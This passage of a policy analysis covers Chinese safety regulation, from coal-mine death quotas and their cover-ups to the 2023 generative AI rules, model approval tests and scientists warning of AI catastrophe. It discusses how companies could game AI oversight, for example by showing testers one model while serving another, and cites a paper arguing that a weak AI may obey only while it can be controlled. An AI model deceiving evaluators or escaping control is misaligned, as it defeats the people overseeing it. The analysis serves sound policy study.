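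The law's Chinese name uses *shengwu anquan*, which can mean either biosafety, the prevention of accidents, or biosecurity, protection against theft and attack. It covers epidemics, biotechnology research, laboratories that handle pathogens, biological weapons and "human genetic resources" (samples such as blood and tissue, and the data from them). Xi took a similarly broad view at a Politburo study session on the subject in September 2021, speaking of biological threats from abroad as well as risks at home. He called for strict control of laboratory samples, animals and waste, and for the orderly commercial use of biotechnology in plant breeding and medicine.

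It is unclear whether the law made laboratories safer. It gives them their own chapter, but China had regulated them since 2004, after the SARS virus escaped from an institute in Beijing, and the punishments are light. A laboratory that handles a dangerous pathogen at too low a safety level receives an order to stop and a warning, and its managers face dismissal only if disease spreads or there are other serious consequences. By contrast, a foreign organisation that collects Chinese genetic resources faces a fine of 1 to 10 million yuan, and more if it has made large profits. The law sets the same range of fines for anyone, Chinese or foreign, who does prohibited biotechnology research.

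China's controls on genetic material also predate the pandemic. In 1997 the geneticist Tan Jiazhen wrote to the central government asking it to protect China's genetic resources, and within two years the science ministry had an office to manage their collection and export. The letter behind the 863 programme had received a similarly quick response. The State Council tightened the rules in 2019, before COVID-19, and the ministry added detailed rules in 2023. The Biosecurity Law strengthened these controls by prohibiting foreign organisations, and bodies they control, from collecting or storing the material in China or sending it abroad.

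On paper, the security label did more to control data and foreign access than to make laboratories safer. There is little evidence about practice because China publishes little about inspections of its high-security laboratories, and inspections may have become stricter without outsiders knowing. The government also sometimes put growth ahead of security. In 2024 it let foreign-owned companies work on gene therapy in several free-trade zones, although it kept the rules on genetic resources.

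Scientists who want limits on advanced AI are in a weaker position than He Jiankui's critics, who were asking for a ban that required the state to give up almost nothing. Persuading the leaders that AI is a matter of national security might not help, since the same argument led to the approval of GM corn.

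## Workplace accidents and death quotas

In June 2013, after a fire at a poultry plant in Jilin province killed 121 people, Xi Jinping wrote an instruction that human lives must never be sacrificed for development. China's leaders had been demanding safer workplaces for years. Since 2004 they had set each province a yearly limit on accidental deaths and linked officials' promotions to meeting it. Coal mining, the industry most notorious for accidents, has since become far safer. But mine owners and local officials have also become skilled at hiding deaths and dangers from higher officials.

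### The death ceilings

In January 2004 the State Council announced that it would give every province yearly targets for work safety. These "death ceilings" covered several kinds of accident, including coal mine and road accidents. *Uncovering coal mining accident coverups* (Yang, Krul and Sims, 2022) explains that some targets limited the number of deaths while others limited a rate, such as deaths per million tonnes of coal. Officials' careers and pay depended partly on the results. Some provinces also put pressure on city officials through a rule known as "no safety, no promotion".

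Before the ceilings, local officials won promotion largely through economic growth, which gave them a reason to tolerate dangerous mines and factories. The ceilings were meant to counter that incentive, and they appeared to work. The official count of accidental deaths, most of them on the roads, fell from about 127,000 in 2005 to 72,000 in 2012.

The economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang tested these figures in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017). They compared the deaths provinces reported in each category with that year's ceilings. In every category of accident, they found many totals just under the ceiling and far fewer just above it. If provinces had counted honestly, the two should have been about equally common.

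Manipulation explains a sudden break at the ceiling better than honest effort does. Officials might have produced some of the pattern honestly, by closing mines or policing roads more strictly whenever they came near the limit, but accidents are too random for such precise control. A province that expects 500 deaths from separate accidents will typically miss that number by about 22 (the square root of 500) in either direction, even if its safety measures stay the same.

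Fisman and Wang also found that reported deaths fell more in provinces that had extended the promotion rule to city officials. This could mean that the rule saved lives, that it led more people to falsify figures, or both. Fisman told the American Economic Association that anyone who designs such incentives should imagine being the safety inspector, who can either make workplaces safer or manipulate the measure.

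### How far coal-mine deaths really fell

Deaths in Chinese coal mines fell from 6,995 in 2002 to 316 in 2019, according to official figures. Output more than doubled over the same period. Yang and colleagues report that the death rate fell from 3.85 per million tonnes in 2001 to 0.08 in 2019.

Most of this improvement must be real. Wright (2021), in *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record*, considers it almost certain that progress was remarkable, and the arithmetic supports this. For the death rate not to have fallen, mines in 2019 would have had to hide about 47 deaths for each one they reported, even if they had hidden none in 2001. If the true toll in 2019 was five times the official one, the rate still fell by about 90 percent.

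The state closed or merged thousands of small mines, some of which had death rates almost ten times those of large state mines. Wright also credits economic development, changes in the labour market and the industry's better finances, but finds that state policy was central to the speed and size of the improvement. The death ceilings were only one of these policies, so nobody can say how many lives they saved.

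Yang and colleagues are more sceptical of the official story. They collected 180 cases in which someone had hidden a mining accident or understated its toll, with 1,053 deaths in all. More than two-thirds of the cases occurred at mines with all the required licences. In 153 cases those responsible tried to hide the accident completely. In the other 27 they admitted it but reported too few deaths, and in 25 of these the false number put the accident exactly one class lower in the official system. The class determines who investigates:

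| Deaths | Who investigates | Exposed cover-ups involving local officials |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 3 | County government | 6.8% |
| 3–9 | Prefecture government | 16.2% |
| 10–29 | Provincial government | 33.3% |
| 30 or more | State Council | 80% (4 of 5) |

In March 2013, an explosion killed 36 people at the state-owned Babao mine in Jilin. The mine reported 29 deaths, one below the threshold for a State Council investigation.

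Mine owners also paid families to keep deaths secret. After three miners died at the Baiyun mine in Hunan in 2013, the owner offered each family 1.3 million yuan, about twice the national standard. He would pay the last 300,000 in two instalments, if the deaths stayed secret for one month and then for five. The families agreed and declared that the men had died of a stomach disease.

The sample contains only cover-ups that failed, so it cannot be used to estimate how common cover-ups are. The penalties were mild. In 80 official investigation reports, authorities usually fined the company but closed the mine or suspended its work in only 11.3 percent of cases. Some reports mention an upcoming Party meeting as a motive for concealment, much as the annual political meetings in Wuhan discouraged officials from reporting new cases of COVID-19.

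### Fake doors at Liushenyu

On May 22, 2026, a gas explosion at the Liushenyu mine in Shanxi killed at least 82 people, the worst toll in a Chinese mine since 2009. The official log listed 124 workers underground, but there were 247.

The Reuters reporters Chen and Woo, drawing on state media, describe how the company deceived inspectors. It kept two sets of plans and two surveillance systems, one for the real mine and one for the authorities. Workers built doors of wire mesh and plastic sacks and sprayed them with mortar to look like rock. When someone outside warned of an inspection, they shut the doors and smeared them with coal ash. Miners in the hidden tunnels had no location trackers, and the company deliberately did not install gas monitors. A coal trader cited in Caixin Global (2026) estimated that the mine produced 3.6 million tonnes a year, three times its approved capacity.

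The authorities had reason to be suspicious of the mine. Regulators had flagged the risk two years before the blast, according to Fortune's *82 dead in China’s worst coal mine disaster in years* (2026). In 2025 they found concealed working areas and fined the company, which carried on. The county's Party chief had inspected the mine a few months before the blast and came under investigation soon after it, as Zhang (2026) reported in *In China’s coal country, party chief called to account*.

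In January 2026 the mine safety bureau in Shanxi announced that coal-mine deaths in the province were 71.4 percent lower in 2025 than in 2021, according to GMT8 Press' *During the "14th Five-Year Plan" period, Shanxi's coal production increased* (2026). That figure could be accurate and still omit the danger in mines that run for years with hidden tunnels and no gas monitors before an explosion. This is a serious weakness in a death ceiling, and a similar measure for AI would share it.

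### Wenzhou and Tianjin

On July 23, 2011, a high-speed train ran into another that had stopped on a viaduct near Wenzhou, in eastern China, and 40 people died. Workers buried part of the wreckage at the site, then dug it up within days after a public outcry. Many internet users doubted the official death toll. In August the government limited trains to 300 kilometres an hour on lines built for 350, and cut speeds on slower lines as well. The State Council suspended approvals of new railways, as it had done with nuclear reactors five months earlier. Investigators later blamed faulty signalling equipment and poor management. Trains on the Beijing–Shanghai line returned to 350 kilometres an hour in 2017, and China had no comparable high-speed crash for more than a decade after Wenzhou.

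The explosions at a warehouse in the port of Tianjin on August 12, 2015, left 173 people dead or missing, most of them firefighters and police. Tianjin already had rules, inspectors and an outside assessor, but none of them stopped Ruihai, the company that ran the warehouse. Ruihai stored hazardous chemicals there, including about 800 tonnes of ammonium nitrate, and had operated for months without the proper licence. Chinese rules required such a warehouse to be at least a kilometre from large public buildings and homes, but some apartment blocks were much closer. Courts convicted 49 people, among them local officials and employees of a safety-assessment firm that had supplied false documents for the site.

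### Does censorship make an AI disaster more likely?

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, then at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, argue in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023) that the danger of AI accidents is greatest in China. They write that because the state suppresses news of disasters, the public cannot demand change and the government is seldom forced to learn. They call the result "disaster amnesia" and think it helps explain why nearly four in five Chinese respondents to a 2022 survey said AI's benefits outweigh its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans.

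Their other main concern is haste, because they expect a country trying to catch up in AI to accept more risk than the country in the lead. If something went wrong, local officials would hide it to protect their careers, as they did with SARS. CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), by Drexel and Caleb Withers, similarly finds an "outsized likelihood" that an AI catastrophe would start in China. It cites the push to accelerate AI, the Party's record of mismanaging crises and its censorship of accidents.

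Drexel and Kelley write that the United States also faces a high risk of damaging failures because it leads in developing new AI capabilities. They anticipate the objection that China regulates AI more than the United States does, and answer that much of this regulation aims only to keep companies obedient to the government and able to compete.

The coal industry's record is hard to reconcile with disaster amnesia. Its death rate fell by about 98 percent under the same censorship, mainly because the central government wanted fewer deaths and closed dangerous mines. Public pressure can make a government learn, but China's leaders had their own reasons to act. The state also sometimes publishes details of accidents. Four days after the Liushenyu explosion, Xinhua was describing the fake doors. Drexel and Kelley mention Wenzhou as a case where loudly announced reforms had little effect on public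 safety, but the slower trains and the railway's later record do not fit that account well.

China has also shown that it can slow an industry after a disaster. In June 2026, while inspectors checked mines, coal output was 9.7 percent lower than a year earlier, according to Mining Weekly's *China's June coal output falls 9.7% year-on-year after mine accident* (2026). Dichosa's *China's Coal Output Posts Biggest Drop Since 2016* (2026) reports that this was the steepest annual drop since 2016. Slowing AI would be a harder choice, since the government sees itself in a race with the United States.

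The comparison between countries is also flawed because Drexel and Kelley list many Chinese disasters without comparing accident rates, and underreporting is common elsewhere. Yang and colleagues cite research, much of it from other countries, in which employees failed to report between 29 and 81 percent of work-related injuries and illnesses. Most of those are far less serious than an explosion that kills dozens of people, so this research is only a partial answer to the charge against China.

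The evidence from mining supports Drexel and Kelley much more strongly on concealment by companies and local officials. The central government spent two decades using career incentives, criminal penalties and electronic monitoring to try to get honest reports from mines, but at Liushenyu it still did not know how many people were underground. China Daily's *Two officials falsified time of Huize mine accident* (October 2026) reported another case. A county that depends on an AI company for jobs and taxes might protect it in the same way.

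The coal industry also had many chances to learn, because thousands of miners died every year in accidents that were mostly too small to threaten the country. Its improved safety record is therefore poor evidence that China would prevent a first AI catastrophe.

### AI safety measures that companies could game

A count of AI incidents would be easy to falsify. If a rule required a national investigation whenever an AI system caused more than a certain amount of damage, companies and local officials would have a reason to report slightly less, just as the Babao mine had a reason to report 29 deaths. Damage from AI would also be easier to underreport than deaths, because investigators can count bodies but often cannot tell how much damage an AI system caused or whether it was responsible at all.

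Developers could evade thresholds based on computing power in a similar way. The European Union, for example, imposes extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. If China did the same, a developer could report a figure just below the threshold. Regulators could look for reports clustered suspiciously just below it, as Fisman and Wang did, but companies train too few large models each year for this test to reveal much.

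A company could also submit one version of a model for official testing and offer customers another, much like Liushenyu's two sets of plans. Regulators could catch this by testing the public version themselves, without warning. Models that a company uses only internally and never registers would be harder to check. Outside auditors might help, although Tianjin shows that an assessor can be part of the deception. Developers who evaluate their own models and publish the results can also choose the tests.

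Employees are probably the best source of information about hidden models. At Liushenyu, more than a hundred miners worked in the secret tunnels that inspectors didn't know about. But Kelley told Joe Webster, in *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, that whistleblowers in China have essentially no protection, so an engineer who reported an unregistered model would be taking a considerable risk.

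## The 2023 rules on generative AI

Chinese companies already have to test their chatbots before offering them to the public, mainly for politically unacceptable answers. The rules behind these tests came quickly after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published draft rules for generative AI (models that produce text, images, audio or video) on April 11, 2023. The final version took effect on August 15, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release, whereas the rules on recommendation algorithms took more than four years.

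The law professor Angela Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that by February 2023 the authorities had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms. The CAC, whose predecessor was part of the Party's propaganda department, did not need a warning from scientists. Zhang thinks fear of losing control over public discussion has been the main reason for China's early regulation of AI.

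The agency was also well prepared. Its 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms had set up an algorithm registry. Sheehan (2024) points out in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* that its rules on deepfakes, signed in the month of ChatGPT's release, already covered machine-written text. The speed therefore reflects existing tools as well as political alarm. Rules on a less familiar danger, such as AI-designed pathogens, would probably take longer.

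### The draft and the final text

The table compares the CAC's draft, as translated in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), with the final rules, the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Interim Measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
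| Political content | Output must reflect "Socialist Core Values". Bans subversion, separatism and anything that may upset "economic order or social order" | Providers and users must uphold the same values. The ban adds harm to the nation's image and drops economic order |
| Accuracy | Output must be "true and accurate" | Providers must take "effective measures" to make output more accurate and reliable |
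| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Registration | Every service for the public needs a security assessment and registration | Only services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people need them |
| Unlawful output | Providers must prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining the model | Providers must correct the model and report to the authorities, with no deadline |
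| Systems not offered to the public | No clear exemption | Exempt |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious cases that other laws do not cover | None of their own, but the authorities can suspend a service |

No company could have met the draft's standard of accuracy, because language models sometimes invent facts. Nor could anyone guarantee the truth of training data collected from much of the internet. Angela Zhang describes the change as a move towards a negligence standard, under which a provider that takes proper care does not break the rules just because its model makes a mistake. But the final rules kept the ban on political content almost intact and slightly expanded it.

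The final rules exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. This exemption matters most for catastrophic risk. The draft was ambiguous about research and development. In DigiChina's translation, it applies to the "research, development, and use" of generative AI products as well as to public services, but the Chinese sentence can also mean that it covers research and development only when they lead to a public service.

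Exempting models that outsiders cannot use makes sense in a rule about public speech, since those models have little influence on public opinion. But a developer could therefore train the most capable model in China and run it internally without being subject to the measures. Such a model might escape its developer's control before anyone had applied to register it.

### Why the final text was softer

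The public could comment on the draft until May 10. Sun and Zeng note in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* that companies and legal experts also made public statements about it. Scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing milder wording, according to a 2025 Carnegie Endowment study by Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan. The search company Baidu, which had released its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users a month before the draft, quietly lobbied for similar changes.

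Economic ministries may have had more influence. The CAC issued the draft alone, but seven agencies issued the final measures, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, signed second. In China, the order of signatures roughly reflects each agency's influence. Angela Zhang describes the planning agency and the ministries of science and industry as a counterweight to the CAC, because all three promote AI. She considers the final text a credible sign that officials who favoured development had prevailed. The negotiations were not public, so her conclusion rests largely on comparing the draft and final texts and their signatories.

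These officials had a strong case in 2023. The economy had grown by only 3.1 percent the year before, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June. American export controls threatened China's supply of advanced chips, and ChatGPT had shown that Chinese companies were behind. In an analysis of the final rules, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan used as a heading a version of the Party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. Zhang and Baidu later helped draft the technical requirements that put the rules into practice.

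Experts disagree about how lenient the measures were. Angela Zhang argues that they give the public little protection and serve mainly to reassure investors after the crackdown on technology companies in 2020–2022. The Carnegie Endowment study still calls the requirements highly burdensome for developers. Each description fits a different part of the rules. Companies must do a great deal of work to control content, while the provisions on matters such as copyright mostly repeat older laws without settling what counts as a violation.

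Economic arguments therefore weakened a rule that served political security. The final rules replaced guarantees with duties of care and exempted many systems from registration, but they did not permit any political message that had been forbidden. If the economic ministries could weaken a rule that protected the Party's control of speech, they could presumably also weaken a costly rule against a danger that no one had yet seen. Angela Zhang warns that China's leniency could allow AI accidents, or even disasters, before regulators catch up.

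### How a model gets approved

The Interim Measures do not explain how officials should judge a model. TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, provided the details in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). In April 2025 the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued a national standard based on those requirements, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect that November. The standard is formally a recommendation, but its stated purposes include supporting registration, so a company that wants approval has good reason to follow it.

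Both documents list 31 risks. To show that its model avoids them, a company has to go through four main steps:

1. It takes samples from each source of training data, such as a website, before and after collecting the data. If more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", it cannot use the source.
2. It filters the data, and people then check at least 4,000 random items. At least 96 percent must be acceptable. Software checks at least a tenth of all the data, and there the figure is 98 percent.
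3. It writes at least 2,000 test questions designed to provoke the listed risks, and updates them monthly. People check the model's answers to at least 1,000 of these questions, and software also checks at least 1,000. Each time, at least 90 percent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.
4. It tests when the model refuses to answer. Given at least 300 questions that it should refuse, the model must refuse 95 percent or more. Given at least 300 that it should answer, it may refuse no more than 5 percent.

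The questions that a general-purpose model should answer must include some about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. To pass, a company's chatbot therefore has to give acceptable answers about politics rather than refuse to discuss it.

A company may do the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it. Under the 2024 version, its legal representative and the managers responsible for the assessment must sign the report. According to the Carnegie Endowment study, the CAC has also sent specialised teams to audit companies, focusing heavily on answers to politically sensitive questions.

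The number of generative AI services registered with the CAC rose from 64 in 2023 to 238 in 2024. The study treats the faster approvals as a sign that the authorities had become more confident about controlling chatbots, although companies were also launching more of them. The figures show that the registration system was working, but not how reliable the tests were. The American translators of the 2025 standard doubt that officials can enforce its stricter parts while companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so often.

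### What the 31 risks leave out

The standard divides the risks into five groups and sets a minimum number of test questions for each risk. The last row of this table is not part of the standard:

| Group | Number of risks | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 |
| Commercial violations, such as copyright infringement | 5 | 20 |
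| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 20 |
| Inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | 20 |
| Mass-casualty weapons or loss of control | 0 | 0 |

All eight risks in the first group fall under a political heading, but some, including the promotion of terrorism, violence and pornography, would worry most governments. Three clearly concern the state's authority: subversion, separatism, and harm to national security or the nation's image. The list names no catastrophic risk. Officials could perhaps treat instructions for making a nerve agent as "endangering national security", but the standard does not require test questions about them.

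Adding such a risk to the list would not help much by itself. The 90 percent pass rate applies to the whole sample, and 20 questions make up only 1 percent of a bank of 2,000, so a model could fail all 20 and still pass. The government can tolerate some bad answers about politics because a chatbot replies to one user at a time, as the Carnegie Endowment study points out, while a social media post can reach millions. But a single useful answer about biological weapons could do unacceptable harm if it reached the wrong person.

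In one sentence of its 2024 document, TC260 told companies to pay attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to consider whether a model could help create malware or biological or chemical weapons. It set no test or pass mark for any of these. The 2025 national standard, now the document closest to the approval process, omits the sentence. The drafters may have wanted the standard to contain only things an assessor could check, and TC260 had meanwhile covered extreme risks in its non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework.

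The new standard did add some technical safeguards. It requires companies to check their models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, and sets new rules for models that run on a user's own device. But it no longer requires companies that build on another company's model to choose a registered one.

Despite their name, the Interim Measures were still the basis of the system in 2026. Since September 2025, separate binding rules have required providers to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata. That same month, TC260 issued non-binding guidelines on responding to AI emergencies, with four levels of severity. In October 2025, lawmakers amended the Cybersecurity Law to include general language on monitoring and assessing AI risks. None of this created a mandatory test for catastrophic risk. In June 2026, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues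 were still recommending that regulators introduce one, in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

### Does "AI safety" mean regime security?

Bethany Allen, Nathan Attrill and Fergus Ryan, analysts at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), argue in Open Forum's *‘AI safety’ also means protection from authoritarian abuse* that the Chinese government's definition of AI safety "prioritises regime security above human wellbeing". They point to automated censorship of text and images, language models developed to monitor what people say in Uyghur and Tibetan, and the use of AI by police, courts and prisons.

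Most of this evidence concerns how the state uses AI rather than what its safety rules cover. The list of risks gives the claim some support. The political group comes first, and a company's filter must contain at least 200 keywords for each political risk, twice as many as for each kind of discrimination. The standard sets no minimum number of keywords for the other three groups. The effects can also reach other countries. The Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, reports that an exported Chinese model can keep its "political security" settings even after a foreign developer adapts it.

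But 23 of the 31 risks fall outside the political group, and many of them are harms to ordinary people, such as discrimination, defamation and the misuse of personal data. ASPI's claim is therefore too strong as a description of everything the rules mean by *anquan*, though it better describes why the rules exist. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) concludes that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, and that privacy, discrimination and the effects on workers have been secondary.

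Zhang, Kodama and colleagues accept that the current rules mainly target harmful content and security problems. But they argue that regulators, who can already require tests before release, monitor models afterwards and set numerical pass marks, could apply the same methods to biological weapons or loss of control. The name of one of the six co-authors, Geng Hong of Fudan University, also appears among the drafters of the 2025 standard, so the idea may have some support among the people who write the tests.

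The CAC set a precedent for this when it extended the registry it had created for recommendation algorithms to chatbots. Sheehan and Singer also expect China to turn voluntary guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does.

Extending the tests to catastrophic risk would require more than adding questions. The present tests check whether a model produces forbidden content, but a test for dangerous capabilities has to establish what the model could do if someone removed its safeguards. This is a particular concern with open models, which anyone can download and retrain. Regulators would also need a separate limit for each catastrophic risk, so that good answers on other subjects could not make up for a dangerous one. Finally, they would have to end the exemption for models that companies use only internally, which would extend the rules to research and development,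 an area the government chose to leave out in 2023.

### Limits on public debate

Public anger could in theory push the government to go further, but critics of AI in China have little room to organise. The Human Rights Foundation, which worked with ASPI on its research, argues that the state has systematically silenced journalists, labour advocates and human rights lawyers who challenge harms from AI (HRF, 2026). It warns foreign policymakers not to mistake the lack of visible opposition for public agreement. The foundation's short statement gives no figures or individual cases, so it does not show how often the state silences these critics.

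Journalists have changed China's AI rules at least once. Sheehan recounts that protections for delivery couriers came within about a year of a 2020 magazine article. But that article criticised private companies, so the state could side with the couriers without admitting fault. People who criticise the state's own use of AI for surveillance have faced censorship and reprisals, according to HRF.

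The companies and scholars whose objections shaped the final 2023 rules asked for looser requirements. People who wanted stricter rules on catastrophic risk had no victims comparable to the injured couriers whose cases could rouse the public.

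## The scientists who warned about AI and the institute they founded

Chinese scientists who warn of an AI catastrophe cannot point to victims, but several of them have better access to the government than most critics of a technology. Some advise ministries or run state-backed laboratories, and one has lectured the Politburo. In February 2025, a group of these scientists launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. It now represents China on AI safety abroad, but its effect on domestic policy is much harder to find.

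### Gao Wen's paper of 2021

In 2021, Gao Wen, a dean at Peking University who had already given his Politburo lecture, published a paper with Huang Tiejun and five colleagues on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the full range of tasks people can. They identified three sources of danger: people cannot see how a model reaches its answers, algorithms and hardware can fail, and a conscious AI might stop obeying. They warned that an AGI able to redesign itself might improve faster and faster until it far surpassed human intelligence, in which case "the default result will inevitably be catastrophic" unless people take countermeasures.

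The paper also explains why testing might not help. A weak AI may obey only because people can still control it, so good behaviour in early tests is poor evidence of what it will do once it is stronger. China's approval tests for chatbots have this limitation because they judge a model by its answers.

Many of these ideas come from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The paper's remedies are less coherent. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that the paper recommends evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give AI human values, then calls the same approach extremely difficult. The paper also proposes that humanity "design a controlled intelligence explosion" and that China train more AGI specialists, but it does not ask anyone to stop developing AI.

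The Chinese Academy of Engineering funded the work through an advisory project on AI *anquan* and "independent control", a phrase that in Chinese policy usually means freedom from foreign technology. In the same issue of the academy's journal, *Development of Content Security Based on Artificial Intelligence* (Zhu and Wang, 2021) proposed using AI for "content security". Zhu and Wang defined this partly as making sure that information meets political requirements, and they wanted the state to build a large simulator for attack and defence in public opinion. The academy's project treated runaway AGI and unwelcome opinions as parts of one subject. By early 2022 China had binding rules on recommendation algorithms and none on AGI. The two papers don't explain this difference, since the CAC had been working on the algorithm rules for years, but only content security had the backing of a powerful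 regulator.

Wang Yanyu, a historian of science at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, warned about AI before Gao and his colleagues did. In 2020 Wang argued that ethical codes and self-regulation by companies could not contain the risks of future AI, and that scholars should create a research field to study them.

### Who gives the warnings

The table shows the positions of the best-known experts and their links to policymakers. It draws mainly on Sheehan and on a Carnegie Endowment study, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025).

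| Expert | Position | Link to policymakers |
|---|---|---|
| Gao Wen | Dean at Peking University, head of a major AI laboratory | Lectured the Politburo in 2018, sits on high-level science advisory bodies |
| Andrew Yao | Dean at Tsinghua University, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize | Received a public letter of praise from Xi in 2024 |
| Xue Lan | Dean at Tsinghua, specialist in technology policy | Advises the State Council, chaired the science ministry's committee on AI governance |
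| Zeng Yi | Professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Member of the same committee, heads an AI safety institute for the city of Beijing |
| Zhou Bowen | Director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory | Runs a state-backed laboratory |
| Huang Tiejun | Chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Runs a state-backed laboratory |
| Zhang Hongjiang | Founding chairman of BAAI | Through BAAI |

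These links do not show that anyone used them to warn China's leaders about a possible catastrophe. In his letter, Xi praised Yao's scientific work, and Gao gave his lecture three years before the AGI paper. If any of them has written an internal reference report on the subject, it would be secret.

Yao has given the bluntest warning. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, he compared advanced AI to a new species many times more powerful than humans and said that unless people acted, "we are going to be eliminated." He returned to China in 2004 after thirty years at American universities, and graduates of his elite computing class at Tsinghua have founded leading AI companies. Zeng has told the United Nations Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. He also signed a 2023 statement, published by an American nonprofit, that ranked this danger with pandemics and nuclear war.

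Xue is more restrained and probably better connected. He, Yao and many foreign scientists warned in a 2024 *Science* article of an "irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". In an earlier version, they asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

Zhou wants AI safety and capability to advance at the same rate. He calls this the "AI-45° Law", because a graph of one against the other would rise at 45 degrees. No common unit measures both, so the law is more useful as a slogan than as a test. But Zhou's laboratory has produced much of China's best research on whether models have dangerous capabilities.

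Huang has written about machines surpassing the human brain since 2015, at first with more hope than fear. In 2023 he signed an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He later argued that people should build stronger defenses against powerful AI instead of making it less capable. BAAI, which he chairs, has not been a major producer of safety research. Zhang Hongjiang, a former Microsoft researcher, joined Yao and Zeng in signing a warning by Chinese and Western scientists in October 2023.

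### The doubters

Most of the scientific doubt on record is about when AGI will arrive. At the conference where Yao spoke of elimination, Gao described AGI as a distant possibility. The mathematician Xu Zongben said in 2020 that it would take several decades. Zhang Bo, the AI pioneer from the 863 programme, wrote in 2018 that existing methods were flawed and true AI was still very far off. In 2022 he dismissed the risk that people would use AI to create weapons, but said that people had already lost control of neural networks while the networks were still rudimentary. Zhou Zhihua, of Nanjing University, wrote in 2018 that mainstream researchers were not aiming for AGI and advised against pursuing it. AI has improved so much since then that some of these scientists may have changed their minds.

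Companies and regulators have more practical reasons to rank the risk low. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) gives four specialists' account of the 2026 World AI Conference. One of them, Alvin Wang Graylin, heard there that China's leading AI developers treat safety as compliance and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities. People close to the regulators told him that "safety" still meant security and control of information. Some developers said American chip restrictions left them too little computing power for tests, though they have an interest in saying so because they want more chips. Graylin does not name his sources, but what they told him about regulators fits the approval tests, which include no questions on loss of control. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) likewise reported in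 September that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable.

### The scientists' dialogues

The scientists who warn of catastrophe have worked closely with foreign colleagues. In October 2023 Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The first meeting's statement called for coordinated global action on uncontrolled AI development. According to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, Zhang wanted governments and companies to "invest heavily" in safety research.

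The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, recommended red lines that AI developers should not cross. The signatories included the chief executive of Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer. In September the group met in Venice and discussed the idea that gives Nathan Gardels's article on the meeting its title, *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Xue had led the drafting of a Chinese report with nearly the same title, published in Shanghai that July, so ideas were moving out of China as well as into it.

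After a fourth meeting in Shanghai in 2025, the scientists met at the Royal Society in London in April 2026 and turned to more immediate dangers. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), they warned that groups with little technical skill would gain some of states' cyberattack capabilities within a year. They expected biological misuse to follow soon after, and listed loss of control among the later challenges. This order may help them in Beijing. Graylin thinks proposals about loss of control are unlikely to make much progress with Chinese regulators, while those about cyber, biological and chemical attacks have a better chance.

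### How CnAISDA came about

Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Britain's started with £50 million a year and grew to more than 100 staff. Some of China's leading AI thinkers wanted a Chinese counterpart, and several Chinese speakers said so publicly at a BAAI conference in June 2024. The Party's call that July for a system to supervise AI *anquan* raised their hopes.

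Over the following months, would-be national institutes in Beijing and Shanghai competed, and websites appeared that claimed to represent one. In September 2024 Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". Meanwhile, other governments were forming an international network of institutes without China, as DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes.

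CnAISDA debuted at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing led the official Chinese delegation, which kept a low profile, according to Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*. CnAISDA's main public advocate was Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua, who said it had government support. She also defended open models, a Chinese strength, against Bengio's warning that releasing them could lead to catastrophe.

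CnAISDA has eight founding members:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
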